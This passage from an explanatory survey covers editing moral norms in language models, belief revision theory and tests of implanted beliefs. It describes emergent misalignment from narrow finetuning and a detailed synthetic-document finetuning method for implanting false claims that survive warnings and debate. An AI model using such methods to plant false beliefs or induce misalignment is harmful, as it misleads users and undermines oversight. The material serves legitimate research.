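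General damage to the model doesn't seem to explain this. After harmful ROME edits, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell only from 62.2% to 61.8% on yes-or-no knowledge questions and from 85.2% to 84.6% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy on math problems also stayed at about 99.6%, but that is implausibly high for a model of this size told to give only the final number, so the math test is weak evidence.

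### A changed norm or a general shift

Suppose the shoplifting edit had changed a norm, so that the model now considered it acceptable to profit from other people's wrongdoing. It should then give different answers about an employee who discovers a colleague's theft, but not about euthanasia or sharing credit for a group project. If a single edit changes answers across unrelated scenarios, that is better evidence of a general shift in behavior than of a changed norm. Huang and colleagues describe a shift in "global moral alignment", which fits this interpretation.

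The datasets have roughly equal numbers of each label, so a drop to around 50% on two-choice questions may only mean that the model has stopped distinguishing between the options. A model that consistently preferred the worse option would score close to zero.

Lower accuracy on the dilemmas may not mean worse judgment. In one scenario, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak. The dataset labels refusal as the good action, but many people would disagree. An edited model that chose euthanasia would score lower even if the edit had given it a coherent norm about relieving suffering.

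Finetuning can cause similar shifts on a larger scale. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in many other situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes the original finding by Betley and colleagues that a model trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, which a changed norm about programming would not explain.

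*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to model features that represent a misaligned character. Strengthening one of them, a "toxic persona" feature, increased misalignment, and suppressing it reduced misalignment. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that researchers should ask what dispositions a model has acquired, not only whether it has learned incorrect content. The shoplifting edit might work the same way, by making the model answer as a villain would. Researchers could test this by looking for the same features before and after a single moral edit.

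Emergent misalignment spreads unevenly, however. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), models trained to give harmful answers as tutors also misbehaved when tutoring other subjects, but did so much less when given a different task. The spread seems to depend more on the kind of request than on its subject matter, which is also not what one would expect if training had changed a moral principle.

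*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that such shifts were highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data and may partly reflect artifacts of the data and the evaluation. If a single edit appears to have wide effects, the result therefore needs checking with differently worded edits and questions. Apparently narrow effects also need checking, because *Conditional misalignment* reports bad behavior that appears only when the prompt contains certain cues.

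### What an edit of a norm would have to change

CounterMoral's edit about confession suggests that people need not admit a mistake if they would be punished for it, which is a norm someone could actually hold. If an edit gave a model this norm, at least four things should change.

| What should change | Test question | Answer under the new norm |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on unseen cases | A technician broke a camera at work and will lose her job if anyone finds out. Must she tell her manager? | No |
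| Exceptions | A nurse gave a patient the wrong dose and will lose her job if she says so, but the patient will die if she doesn't. Must she speak up? | Yes, if the norm gives way to saving a life |
| Justifications | Why may the technician keep quiet? | She would be punished for telling |
| Actions | The technician asks for help with her weekly report. | The model helps without urging her to mention the camera |

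None of these questions contains the phrase "confessing to a mistake", so an edit attached to that phrase would have little effect on them.

The exception is especially useful for telling a changed norm from a general shift, because a model that had become callous would probably advise the nurse to keep quiet too. But the editor has to decide what the exceptions are, since the sentence "People need not admit mistakes that would get them punished" includes none. Two people could accept that sentence and still disagree about the nurse, and a model could give either answer and still fit the edit perfectly. Ye and colleagues describe this non-identifiability for facts.

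Models can easily produce justifications for their moral judgments, but these are hard to interpret. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) finds that language models consistently use language, such as appeals to universal principles, that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg associated with the most advanced moral reasoning. It argues that this may be a surface effect of alignment training rather than a sign of underlying beliefs. A better test is to change the fact that the justification relies on. For example, if the technician may keep quiet because she would be punished, she should have to tell her manager at a company that never punishes accidents. A model that correctly cites punishment as the reason but gives the same verdict in both cases isn't basing its verdict on that reason.

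A model's actions need to be tested separately because its judgments can change without its goals changing. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* gives the example of a chatbot whose developers erase everything it knows about poisonous mushrooms so that it cannot help anyone poison people. If the chatbot still had a harmful goal, it could persuade users that picking wild mushrooms is safe. Similarly, a model with the confession edit might still urge the technician to tell her manager. The essay calls for methods that edit actions and goals directly, and for tests in interactive environments.

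CounterMoral doesn't test how an edit affects unseen cases or stated choices, whether it respects exceptions, or whether the model's reasons support its verdicts. BehaviorBench covers only unseen cases and stated choices.

### Where models represent moral judgments

Researchers have looked for moral concepts inside language models, usually with Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Later versions add liberty.

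Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. To find a direction for care, they averaged the model's hidden states over scenarios about care and subtracted the average over scenarios about other concerns:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{care}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other}}$$

They then added a multiple of this direction to the hidden state at one layer and had the model answer a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. Answers about political ideology and other values also shifted.

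Yu and colleagues describe moral concepts in these models as "distributed, layered, and partly disentangled". The individual features most similar to the moral directions were clearest around layers 15 to 19 in the Llama models, but in the early and late layers in Qwen2.5-7B. Still, intervening at a single layer was enough to change the answers, and directions built from only ten features usually worked at least as well as the full directions. A small change can apparently have a large effect on moral knowledge, even if that knowledge is distributed.

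Such a change is much less specific than a change to a norm, though, because adding the care direction should make the model give more weight to care in general rather than change its judgment of one kind of act.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares the directions for different moral foundations in small OLMo models. A classifier trained to tell sentences about each foundation from neutral ones gave one direction per foundation. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the average similarity between these directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts. The moral directions are therefore distinct but related, so an edit to one might affect the others.

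The same study trained classifiers on dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. Most of the direction for such dilemmas was specific to the conflict, and the directions for care and authority explained only part of it. If models also decide dilemmas this way, changing their views on care and on authority separately would not determine their answers when the two conflict. However, the classifiers only separated moral sentences from neutral ones, so they show that a model represents what a sentence is about, not that it judges an act to be wrong.

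Attempts to find individual units for moral judgment have produced less definite results. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, used an automated tool to list the prominent units in the model as it answered 54 moral prompts. Only about 5% of these units had descriptions related to ethics. They note that units with other descriptions could also contribute to moral reasoning, so the low percentage doesn't mean ethics plays a small part in the answers. They didn't intervene on any units to test this.

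*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) switched off part of a tiny two-layer model trained on the Moral Machine dataset, which records people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. A search had identified 45 of 256 units as responsible for weighing the people on each side. Switching them off lowered the model's agreement with the expected choices by only 1.2 percentage points, from about 92%. Either the search picked the wrong units or the rest of the model could weigh the people nearly as well without them.

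*Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) is the study closest to moral reasoning itself. It looks for places where deontological and utilitarian reasoning use the same attention heads but then different feed-forward units. Blocking the units for one kind of reasoning made the model use the other more, even though the prompt mentioned neither theory, and the full method largely preserved the model's general abilities. But the effect lasts only while the intervention is active, and the intervention changes a whole style of moral reasoning rather than one norm.

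These studies don't show whether moral judgments are harder to locate than facts, because none of them traces both in the same way in the same model. Lin and colleagues conclude from their experiments with business experts that evaluative behavior is often not localized or stable enough to edit. But they base this on the limited success of their edits, which is weak evidence about location, as it is for facts.

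The available methods also seem either too narrow or too broad for editing a norm. ROME ties a moral judgment to a particular phrase, so an edit to "stealing from a store" doesn't carry over to "shoplifting". Steering along a moral direction affects answers to a wide range of questions. An edit to a norm about admitting mistakes would have to apply to the technician with the broken camera, make an exception for the nurse, and leave the model's views on theft and euthanasia unchanged.

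## What a correct change of belief would look like

Nobody has worked out what the model should answer for many of the judgments that an edited norm might affect. The general problem of how a rational reasoner should take in new information is called belief revision, and philosophers and computer scientists have studied it since the 1980s.

### Coherence and minimal change

The dominant theory of belief change treats a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from them. People fall far short of this, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted the set as what a person is committed to believing, whether or not they have worked it out. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the theory in 1985, and it is called AGM after their initials.

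When reasoners revise their beliefs, they add a new belief and remove enough old ones to avoid a contradiction. They should also change as little as possible. *Dynamics of Beliefs* justifies this principle of minimal change on the grounds that information takes effort to acquire, so a reasoner should not discard it without a serious reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists six basic postulates for revision. Most of them roughly match one of the standard editing scores.

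| Postulate | In plain words | Closest editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The reasoner accepts the new belief. | Edit success |
| Closure | The reasoner accepts everything that follows from the revised beliefs. | Portability |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent sentences lead to the same revision. | Paraphrase score |
| Inclusion | The reasoner adds only the new belief and what follows from it and the old ones. | Locality |
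| Vacuity | If the new belief contradicts nothing, the reasoner gives up nothing. | Locality |
| Consistency | The revised beliefs don't contradict one another, unless the new belief contradicts itself. | None |

The postulates don't fully protect unrelated beliefs. Most test edits contradict something the model already outputs, so vacuity doesn't apply to them. When vacuity doesn't apply, a reasoner could forget everything except the new belief and its consequences and still satisfy all six postulates. Theorists have since proposed extra conditions to protect unrelated beliefs. Anyone who edits a moral view needs a similar condition and has to decide which other views count as unrelated.

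The right revision also depends on whether the reasoner has learned something new about an unchanged world or the world itself has changed. Suppose you know that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If you learn that it holds a book, you should conclude that there is no magazine. But if you learn that somebody has just put a book there, the magazine may be there too. An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome doesn't specify whether the tower has moved or was always there. If it has moved, the model should still say that it was built in Paris.

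### Which belief should give way

Several different revisions often satisfy both consistency and minimal change. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry. They also believe that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for the subsidy and that she will vote with her party. When they learn that the party will not support the subsidy, they have to give up at least one of their two beliefs about Smith's vote.

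Abe's belief about Smith's vote did not depend on her party, so he still expects her to vote for the subsidy. Bob expected her vote only because of her party, so he concludes that she will not. Both revisions are reasonable, even though the two men agreed on everything about the subsidy before the news. A tester who knew only what they believed could not have determined which revision each man should make.

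In AGM, the reasoner handles such cases by giving up the least entrenched beliefs first. A belief's entrenchment is roughly how useful it is for inquiry and deliberation. Laws of nature, for example, generally outrank single facts because they explain more. But the postulates don't determine how a particular reasoner ranks its beliefs. Testers would have to find out how an edited model's beliefs had supported one another before they could fault it for giving Abe's answer instead of Bob's.

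### Twelve problems for editing

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that editing also faces these difficulties, along with some of its own. They describe 12 open problems in three groups.

| Group | Problems |
|---|---|
| Defining a correct edit | The right conclusions depend on the model's background beliefs. An edit may fit many possible worlds. Some edits have consequences nobody can foresee. Edits come without a source or context. Working out every consequence takes time and computing power. |
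| Building benchmarks | People cannot easily label likely consequences. Many test claims are vague. Testing the correction of errors requires knowing which errors each model makes. |
| Assuming that models have editable beliefs | A model may simulate many speakers. It may be more like a database than an agent. It may never have learned how to revise beliefs. It can express confidence in two different ways. |

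The problem of many possible worlds arises even for simple claims. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. A tester therefore cannot say what probability the edited model should give to Obama being American. Ye and colleagues showed that the data used for an edit do not determine the answers to other questions, but here even an ideal reasoner who fully understood the claim might not know what to conclude.

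The correct consequences of editing a central belief are even harder to determine. For example, if a model were edited to believe that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether it should also believe that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Hase and colleagues point out that such edits would be the most demanding test of a method, but nobody can specify the correct answers. Broad beliefs have the same problem to a lesser degree.

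Edit requests also lack context. A person who hears that the Space Needle is in London can ask who said so and why, but an edit request doesn't include that information. The success postulate assumes that a reasoner always accepts new information, but some later theories of belief revision let the reasoner reject it. Developers may want both kinds of behavior, since a model should accept their corrections but resist false claims from users.

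Likely consequences are difficult to label. Suppose biologists discover a new species and an edit makes a model believe it is a vertebrate. The edit should also change the probability the model assigns to the species being venomous, but most people don't know by how much, and experts might disagree. If the experts split into two camps, the average of their estimates could be a number that none of them accepts.

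Even if researchers agree on how confident a model should be after an edit, the edit might change the wrong expression of that confidence. A model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 80%, or by writing "I am 80% sure" with a probability of 100%. Changing one of these does not necessarily change the other.

### How far a dependent belief should move

AGM deals only with full belief, which a reasoner either has or lacks. Bayesian theories use credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1 that should obey the laws of probability. These theories can specify how much a credence should change when new information makes a claim more likely but not certain.

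Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.2 that a certain woman was born in Paris. It gives a probability of 0.9 that she speaks French if she was born there and 0.1 if she was not. Its overall probability that she speaks French should then be

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26.$$

An edit now raises the probability of Paris to 0.95. Nothing in the edit bears on how birthplace relates to language, so the 0.9 and 0.1 should stay the same, and the probability that she speaks French should rise to

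$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86.$$

An editor that raises the first number but leaves the second at 0.26 has failed, even though its edit success is perfect. The model's answers are also incoherent, because 0.95 and 0.9 together imply a probability of at least 0.855 that she speaks French. Lowering the 0.9 to about 0.27 would restore coherence, but the edit gives no reason to change that belief.

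### A test with known right answers

Ordinary text doesn't come with the right probabilities, so Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate them. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata and made some depend on others, so that where a person studied, for example, affects their likely occupation. A program turned the facts into a corpus of 204 million tokens in a simple formal language, with some deliberate errors. They then trained a transformer with 83 million weights from scratch on this corpus, and it memorized more than 90% of the facts.

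An ideal Bayesian agent learned from the same corpus by counting how often each statement appeared. To find the probability of an occupation, it did the same kind of sum as in the example of the French speaker, over every possible place of study:

$$P(\text{occupation}) = \sum_{\text{school}} P(\text{occupation} \mid \text{school}) \, P(\text{school})$$

For each edit, the agent received just enough evidence to assign the new fact a probability of at least 0.95. The agent's other probabilities then served as the right answers for the edited model. The researchers made the edits with a rank-one version of LoRA that changes the same kind of MLP matrix as ROME.

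The table covers the edits that should have changed the answer to a dependent question. Accuracy is how often the model's answer matched the agent's. Error is the average distance between the model's and the agent's probabilities.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Dependent fact, same subject | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
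| Same relation, other subject | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Other relation, other subject | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The edits always succeeded and hardly affected other subjects, but almost none of the dependent answers changed correctly. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that change. Across all edits, including those that should have left the dependent answer unchanged, accuracy on dependent facts fell from 93% to 76%.

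The model also failed to apply the edit when asked directly whether the new claim was true. It gave the new place of study a high probability as the next words, but didn't rate the complete sentence as true. Averaged across all edits, the gap between these two probabilities grew from 0.40 to 0.52. Other checks, on sentences with "not", "and" and "or", showed similar incoherence before and after editing. The checks for "and" and "or" are less reliable because they assume that the two joined sentences are independent, which the laws of probability do not require.

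The right answer changed in every one of these cases, so a model that kept its old answers would also fall from 97% to about 1%. The fall therefore probably doesn't mean that the edits damaged the model's knowledge. The model may also never have learned how education relates to occupation, because it could predict most of the corpus by memorizing each person separately. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

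The ideal agent's answers also depend on the rules of the artificial world. The agent predicts a person's occupation only from where that person studied, and gives no special weight to sentences about the person's own occupation. This is correct in a world where education alone determines the probability of each occupation. But someone who had read several times that Coates was a Hollywood producer would not usually change their mind on learning that she had attended a different university. The test shows that these edits don't produce the Bayesian agent's answers, but a Bayesian agent with other assumptions could have given different answers.

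### Whether models have beliefs to revise

Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs to revise. Murray Shanahan, for example, argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because at a fundamental level it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but people still track the truth in many areas. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

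Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that an internal state that tracks the truth is a belief only if it is also supposed to be true. Someone who wrongly believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are supposed to help it predict text, so a false state that does this well is not defective. On this view, such a model has no beliefs, and its contradictions are not irrational.

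They think further training can change this. If developers reward a model for truthful answers, truth can become the standard for its internal states, and those states can become beliefs. They acknowledge the objection that human raters reward answers the raters believe, which may be false.

If a model's beliefs are meant to be true, they should also be coherent. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. Whichever is true, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, they would add up to 0.50. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever the facts are.

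To measure a model's credence in a claim, Hofweber and colleagues propose asking whether it is the case and comparing the total probability of answers that agree, $A$, with that of answers that disagree, $D$:

$$\text{credence} = \frac{A}{A + D}$$

If "yes" and similar answers have a total probability of 0.6 and "no" and similar answers have 0.2, the credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The remaining probability is for evasive answers and is excluded.

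They regard an edit as an outside intervention, not as evidence the model has responded to, so they don't think Bayesian rules for learning apply. But the model's new state should still be coherent, however the model reached it. This is a weaker standard than the Bayesian one in the Wikidata test. The model that gives 0.95 for Paris, 0.9 for the link to French and 0.26 for French fails both standards. If it lowered the link to 0.27, it would be coherent but still fail the Bayesian standard.

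Much of the evidence on editing comes from models trained only to predict text, including GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the small model in the Wikidata test. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, failures in those models show the limits of the editing methods but are not failures of rational belief. Experiments on chat models bear more directly on belief.

Another sceptical view is that a model trained on many people's writing simulates speakers and has no beliefs of its own. An edit might then change the beliefs of only one simulated speaker, which could explain why some edits fail when the context changes. Models might instead be like databases, in which case developers are responsible for keeping the contents consistent. Hase and colleagues respond that training a model to give truthful and consistent answers makes it less like a simulator or a database, but they don't know by how much. An edit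 could therefore fail because the method is poor, because the model cannot keep its beliefs consistent, or because the model is still imitating its training data.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether a language model has beliefs, but leave open whether current models do. The criteria apply to an internal state that marks a claim as true or false, and each is a matter of degree. The state should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that negating a sentence changes how it is marked but rewording it does not. It should be uniform, so that the same kind of state marks truth in geography and in arithmetic. The model should also use the state in determining its output. If researchers alter the state that marks "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, a model asked what to take out in the rain might choose a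 newspaper over an umbrella.

No single criterion is enough to show that a belief has changed correctly. Some classifiers identified true statements from a model's hidden states with over 80% accuracy, but their accuracy fell to 40–60% on a set of common facts when the tests included negated sentences. They had apparently learned something that merely coincided with truth in the original data.

To meet the criteria after an edit, a model must represent the new claim as it represents other claims it treats as true, and use it in the same way. Tests of belief depth check for something similar. But the criteria don't specify what else should change, and Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to require any particular relation between a model's beliefs before and after a change to its weights.

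### Evaluative and normative beliefs

The accuracy criterion is difficult to apply to contested claims. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" from accuracy tests because they have no agreed answer. The same reason would exclude most interesting moral and political claims. Coherence tests are still possible because they don't require knowing which claims are true.

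Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, asks whether the usual arguments for coherent credences work for moral claims. In the betting argument, if you would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if lying is always wrong, and 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it isn't, you would pay $1.20 for a certain return of $1. Nobody could settle such bets, but the same is true of a bet on how fast the universe will expand after all intelligent life has died. The certain loss reveals a defect in the credences even if nobody places the bets. Vallinder concludes that the arguments largely carry over, provided that moral claims can be true or false.

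Non-cognitivists deny this and hold that moral judgments express attitudes such as disapproval. They then have to explain what it means to be unsure whether something is wrong, which *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* (2020) calls a difficult challenge. The philosopher Michael Smith points out that you can think murder is much worse than theft, be more confident that murder is wrong than that abortion is, and be more likely to change your mind about some moral judgments than others. The strength of disapproval alone cannot represent all these differences. Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, replies that some versions of non-cognitivism can account for both how confident we are that something is wrong and how wrong we think it is.

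Smith's distinction matters for editing whatever view of morality one holds. If an edit makes "wrong" more probable after "Stealing is", the model may have become more confident that stealing is wrong, or it may now treat stealing as a more serious wrong. The probability alone doesn't distinguish these changes or show whether the judgment would survive an argument against it.

Coherence is also only part of the standard. A researcher can estimate how many people born in Paris speak French and use that figure to calculate how much the model's answer should change. No such count can determine how strongly the norm about admitting mistakes supports the nurse staying silent after giving a patient the wrong dose, because a survey could show only what people think about the nurse, not what they ought to think.

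When a moral principle conflicts with a judgment about a case, it can also be unclear which one to revise. Many philosophers recommend reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust both until they fit together. Vallinder argues that a Bayesian account of this process must allow people to become aware of possibilities they had never considered. Rationality constrains such changes much less than it constrains learning from evidence, so different people could reasonably end up with different views. Similarly, although AGM grew partly out of work on changes in legal codes, researchers have had to modify it extensively to apply it to norms.

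Even a precise moral credence may not determine what a model should do. In Vallinder's example, someone is 90% confident that animal welfare doesn't matter. A meal with meat has a value of 15 if that view is true and −100 if it is false, while a meal without meat has a value of 10 either way. The expected value of eating meat is 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 100 = 3.5, which is less than 10. The person could therefore coherently refuse meat while believing that eating it is probably fine. But the calculation assumes that values from rival moral theories share a common scale, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* says it is unclear how, if at all, expected utility theory extends to uncertainty about morality. A tester should therefore be careful about inferring a moral belief from a single choice.

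A more practical standard could come from the model's own earlier judgments. Hase and colleagues describe an experiment by Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson that compared a model's later probabilities with its earlier ones instead of with those of an ideal agent. For a moral edit, a tester could first ask the unedited model to assume that people need not admit mistakes that would get them punished. Suppose that, under this assumption, the model gave a probability of 0.9 that the technician with the broken camera is allowed to keep quiet and 0.2 that the nurse is. If an edit raised the model's probability for the norm itself to 0.95, its probability for the technician should be at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and its probability for the nurse should be at most 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.24.

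Researchers could run this test without knowing the right moral answer, but it would suit only edits meant to leave the links between the norm and particular cases unchanged. An editor who wanted the model to weigh the norm differently against a patient's life would be trying to change the 0.2, and would have to specify a new value.

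## Tests of whether an implanted claim is believed

If an edit changes a model's belief, the model should use the new claim in tasks that don't mention it, keep to it when someone disputes it, and represent it internally as it represents its other knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use "belief depth" to mean how fully an implanted claim meets these conditions. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by three methods. Prompting states the claim in a system prompt, which comes before the conversation. AlphaEdit changes the model's weights to insert single sentences. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains the model on thousands of generated documents that treat the claim as true.

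AlphaEdit did badly on almost every test. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a claim without producing a coherent belief. Prompting made the model use the claims, but the model often dropped them when challenged. Claims implanted with SDF often behaved like ordinary knowledge, although those that contradicted basic knowledge, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity, remained fragile.

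### Four grades of false claim

The researchers grouped the claims by how much of the model's existing knowledge each one contradicts.

| Grade | Claims | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | 5 | The December 2024 uprising against Bashar al-Assad failed | Nothing in the training data |
| Event before the training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 | News reports |
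| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F | Common or basic scientific knowledge |

Each claim comes with a several-paragraph account of a world in which it is true. The account of the cake claim adds that bakers use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. These details make a claim more believable and answer some questions that editing the claim alone would leave open. For example, an account of a world where gravity follows an inverse-cube law could specify whether the Earth's year has a different length.

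SDF tended to work better when the unedited model gave the false answer a higher probability in a multiple-choice test. Slocum and colleagues report correlations of 0.39 to 0.64, depending on the test.

### How SDF turns an account into training data

SDF has three steps:

1. A language model lists kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and then ideas for particular documents of each kind. It writes the documents and revises each one.
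2. The researchers add a short tag to the start of each document and mix 40,000 documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts.
3. They train the model to predict the next token of these texts, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

The documents average about 500 tokens, so each claim needs about 20 million tokens of generated text, which cost roughly $80 with the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

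The tag and the web texts keep the model from bringing up the claim everywhere. Without them, a model that had learned false trial results for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might cite those results when a user asked how regulators assess drugs for rare diseases. Training does not teach the model to write the tag, so the model learns to discuss the claim mainly when the tag comes first. Even with both the tag and the web texts, SDF models mentioned the topic somewhat more often than the unedited model.

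Implanting a claim usually took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and adding more continued to help with egregious claims. Generating the same total of 40,000 documents from more distinct prompts hardly changed answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on indirect tests. Documents also worked better when they stated the claim clearly and agreed with one another. Realism and credible sources mattered much less.

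When every document began with a notice that it had been written to make language models believe something false, belief fell only for the egregious claims. A person who read 40,000 documents with this notice would presumably not believe them, so SDF seems to work more by repetition in varied contexts than by giving the model good reasons.

### How AlphaEdit received the same account

AlphaEdit needs a subject and a short object to replace, so the researchers broke each account into single-sentence facts. Claude Sonnet 4 then rewrote each fact as an edit, for example changing the object in "The optimal temperature for cake baking is" from 350°F to 450°F.

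Many sentences were hard to handle this way. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is compact, but it doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it with the other edits. Adding the state, the year and what the vote was about identifies the amendment but makes the introduction longer. The subject's key also carries information about the words before it, so with a long introduction the edit attaches partly to the introduction.

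For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts per claim, each as convincing as possible. For each claim, the researchers kept the prompt that worked best when the model had to choose between the true and the false account.

### Using the claim in other tasks

Three tests measure generality, which is how far the model uses a claim beyond direct questions about it. For the cake claim, they look like this:

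- **Downstream tasks:** The model writes code for a smart oven or builds a web page with a recipe.
- **Causal implications:** The model answers a question about a consequence, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs for high temperatures.
- **Rough estimates:** The model estimates a quantity such as a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

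Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each response matched the false account or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses. Prompted and SDF models used most claims in all three tests but used egregious ones less often. AlphaEdit models mostly did not use the claims. The results for events after the training data ends are less informative, because even the unedited model often favored the false version. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, so it seemed more plausible that they had not happened.

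AlphaEdit's failure is unsurprising, since a request for oven software may not contain the phrase the edit is attached to. SDF shows the model the claim in thousands of settings, so it does not depend on one phrase. SDF models gave the implanted answers at the same rate in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, even though all the generated documents were in English.

The estimates are weaker evidence of belief than they seem. One false claim is that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The researchers asked the models to estimate the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programs that combine psychology and finance in the northeastern United States. The SDF model cited the invented research and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited it but estimated $23 million, almost the same as the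 $23.4 million from the AlphaEdit model, which did not cite it. The judge was instructed to look for specific details of the false account, so the test mainly measures whether the model mentions the claim, and SDF makes that more likely.

Code is better evidence of belief because the claim can determine what the program does. If a model writes code that sets the oven to the implanted 450°F, that is hard to explain as a stray mention.

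### Resistance to challenge

The researchers also tested whether models would give up the claims. In one test, they told the model in a system prompt, "You were just finetuned on something false," and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In other tests, the model had to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, or debate another language model for four turns.

The warning reduced belief only slightly in SDF models but substantially in prompted ones. The model edited with AlphaEdit replied that it was "not bound by any finetuning" and correctly said that the Kansas amendment had failed. The SDF model still said that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. SDF models also mostly failed to find the errors in texts supporting the implanted claims and kept their position in debates, except on some egregious claims.

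Holding to a claim in a debate is weak evidence of belief if the opposing arguments are poor. In the published debate about Kansas, the opponent argued that a four-point margin was too narrow to have such immediate legal effects. A well-informed person could reasonably have dismissed this poor argument, but the prompted model ended up calling its own account "problematic".

Belief in the false claims fell substantially when the researchers gave SDF models stronger evidence, in the form of what looked like web search results containing the true account. But search results with the false account also persuaded the unedited model, and for most kinds of claim the effect was about as large. By this measure, many implanted claims were roughly as stable as the model's genuine knowledge. Still, an SDF model that can search the web may soon stop believing a false claim.

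Models sometimes treated an egregious claim as true in one test and false in another. A model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Under the working definition, a belief is a stable disposition, but this model's acceptance of the law depended on how the question was put. When the researchers showed models both the true and false accounts and asked which was more likely, neither prompting nor SDF did well on egregious claims.

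### Whether more reasoning exposes the falsehood

Longer reasoning might reveal conflicts between a false claim and the rest of a model's knowledge. To test this, the researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and varied how long it reasoned before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens. They also told it to look for contradictions and to question how reliable its knowledge was.

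More reasoning did not consistently reduce belief. In one answer, a model cited the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still answered 450°F. Models switched between the true and false versions partway through their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. These switches were usually toward the truth on egregious claims and toward the falsehood on more plausible ones.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that models may not yet have learned in training to use reasoning to question their beliefs. This seems plausible, because most reasoning tasks reward finding an answer from accepted facts. Later training could change this behavior. Larger models in the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-4.1 families accepted the claims at least as readily as smaller ones. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026.

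Teaching a model about SDF beforehand also did not make a claim harder to implant. The researchers first trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the method, and this had no effect on the results.

### What truth probes measure

Behavior can't rule out that a model represents a claim as false while acting as if it were true. The researchers therefore used truth probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's hidden states whether a statement is true. Their standard probe computes

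$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

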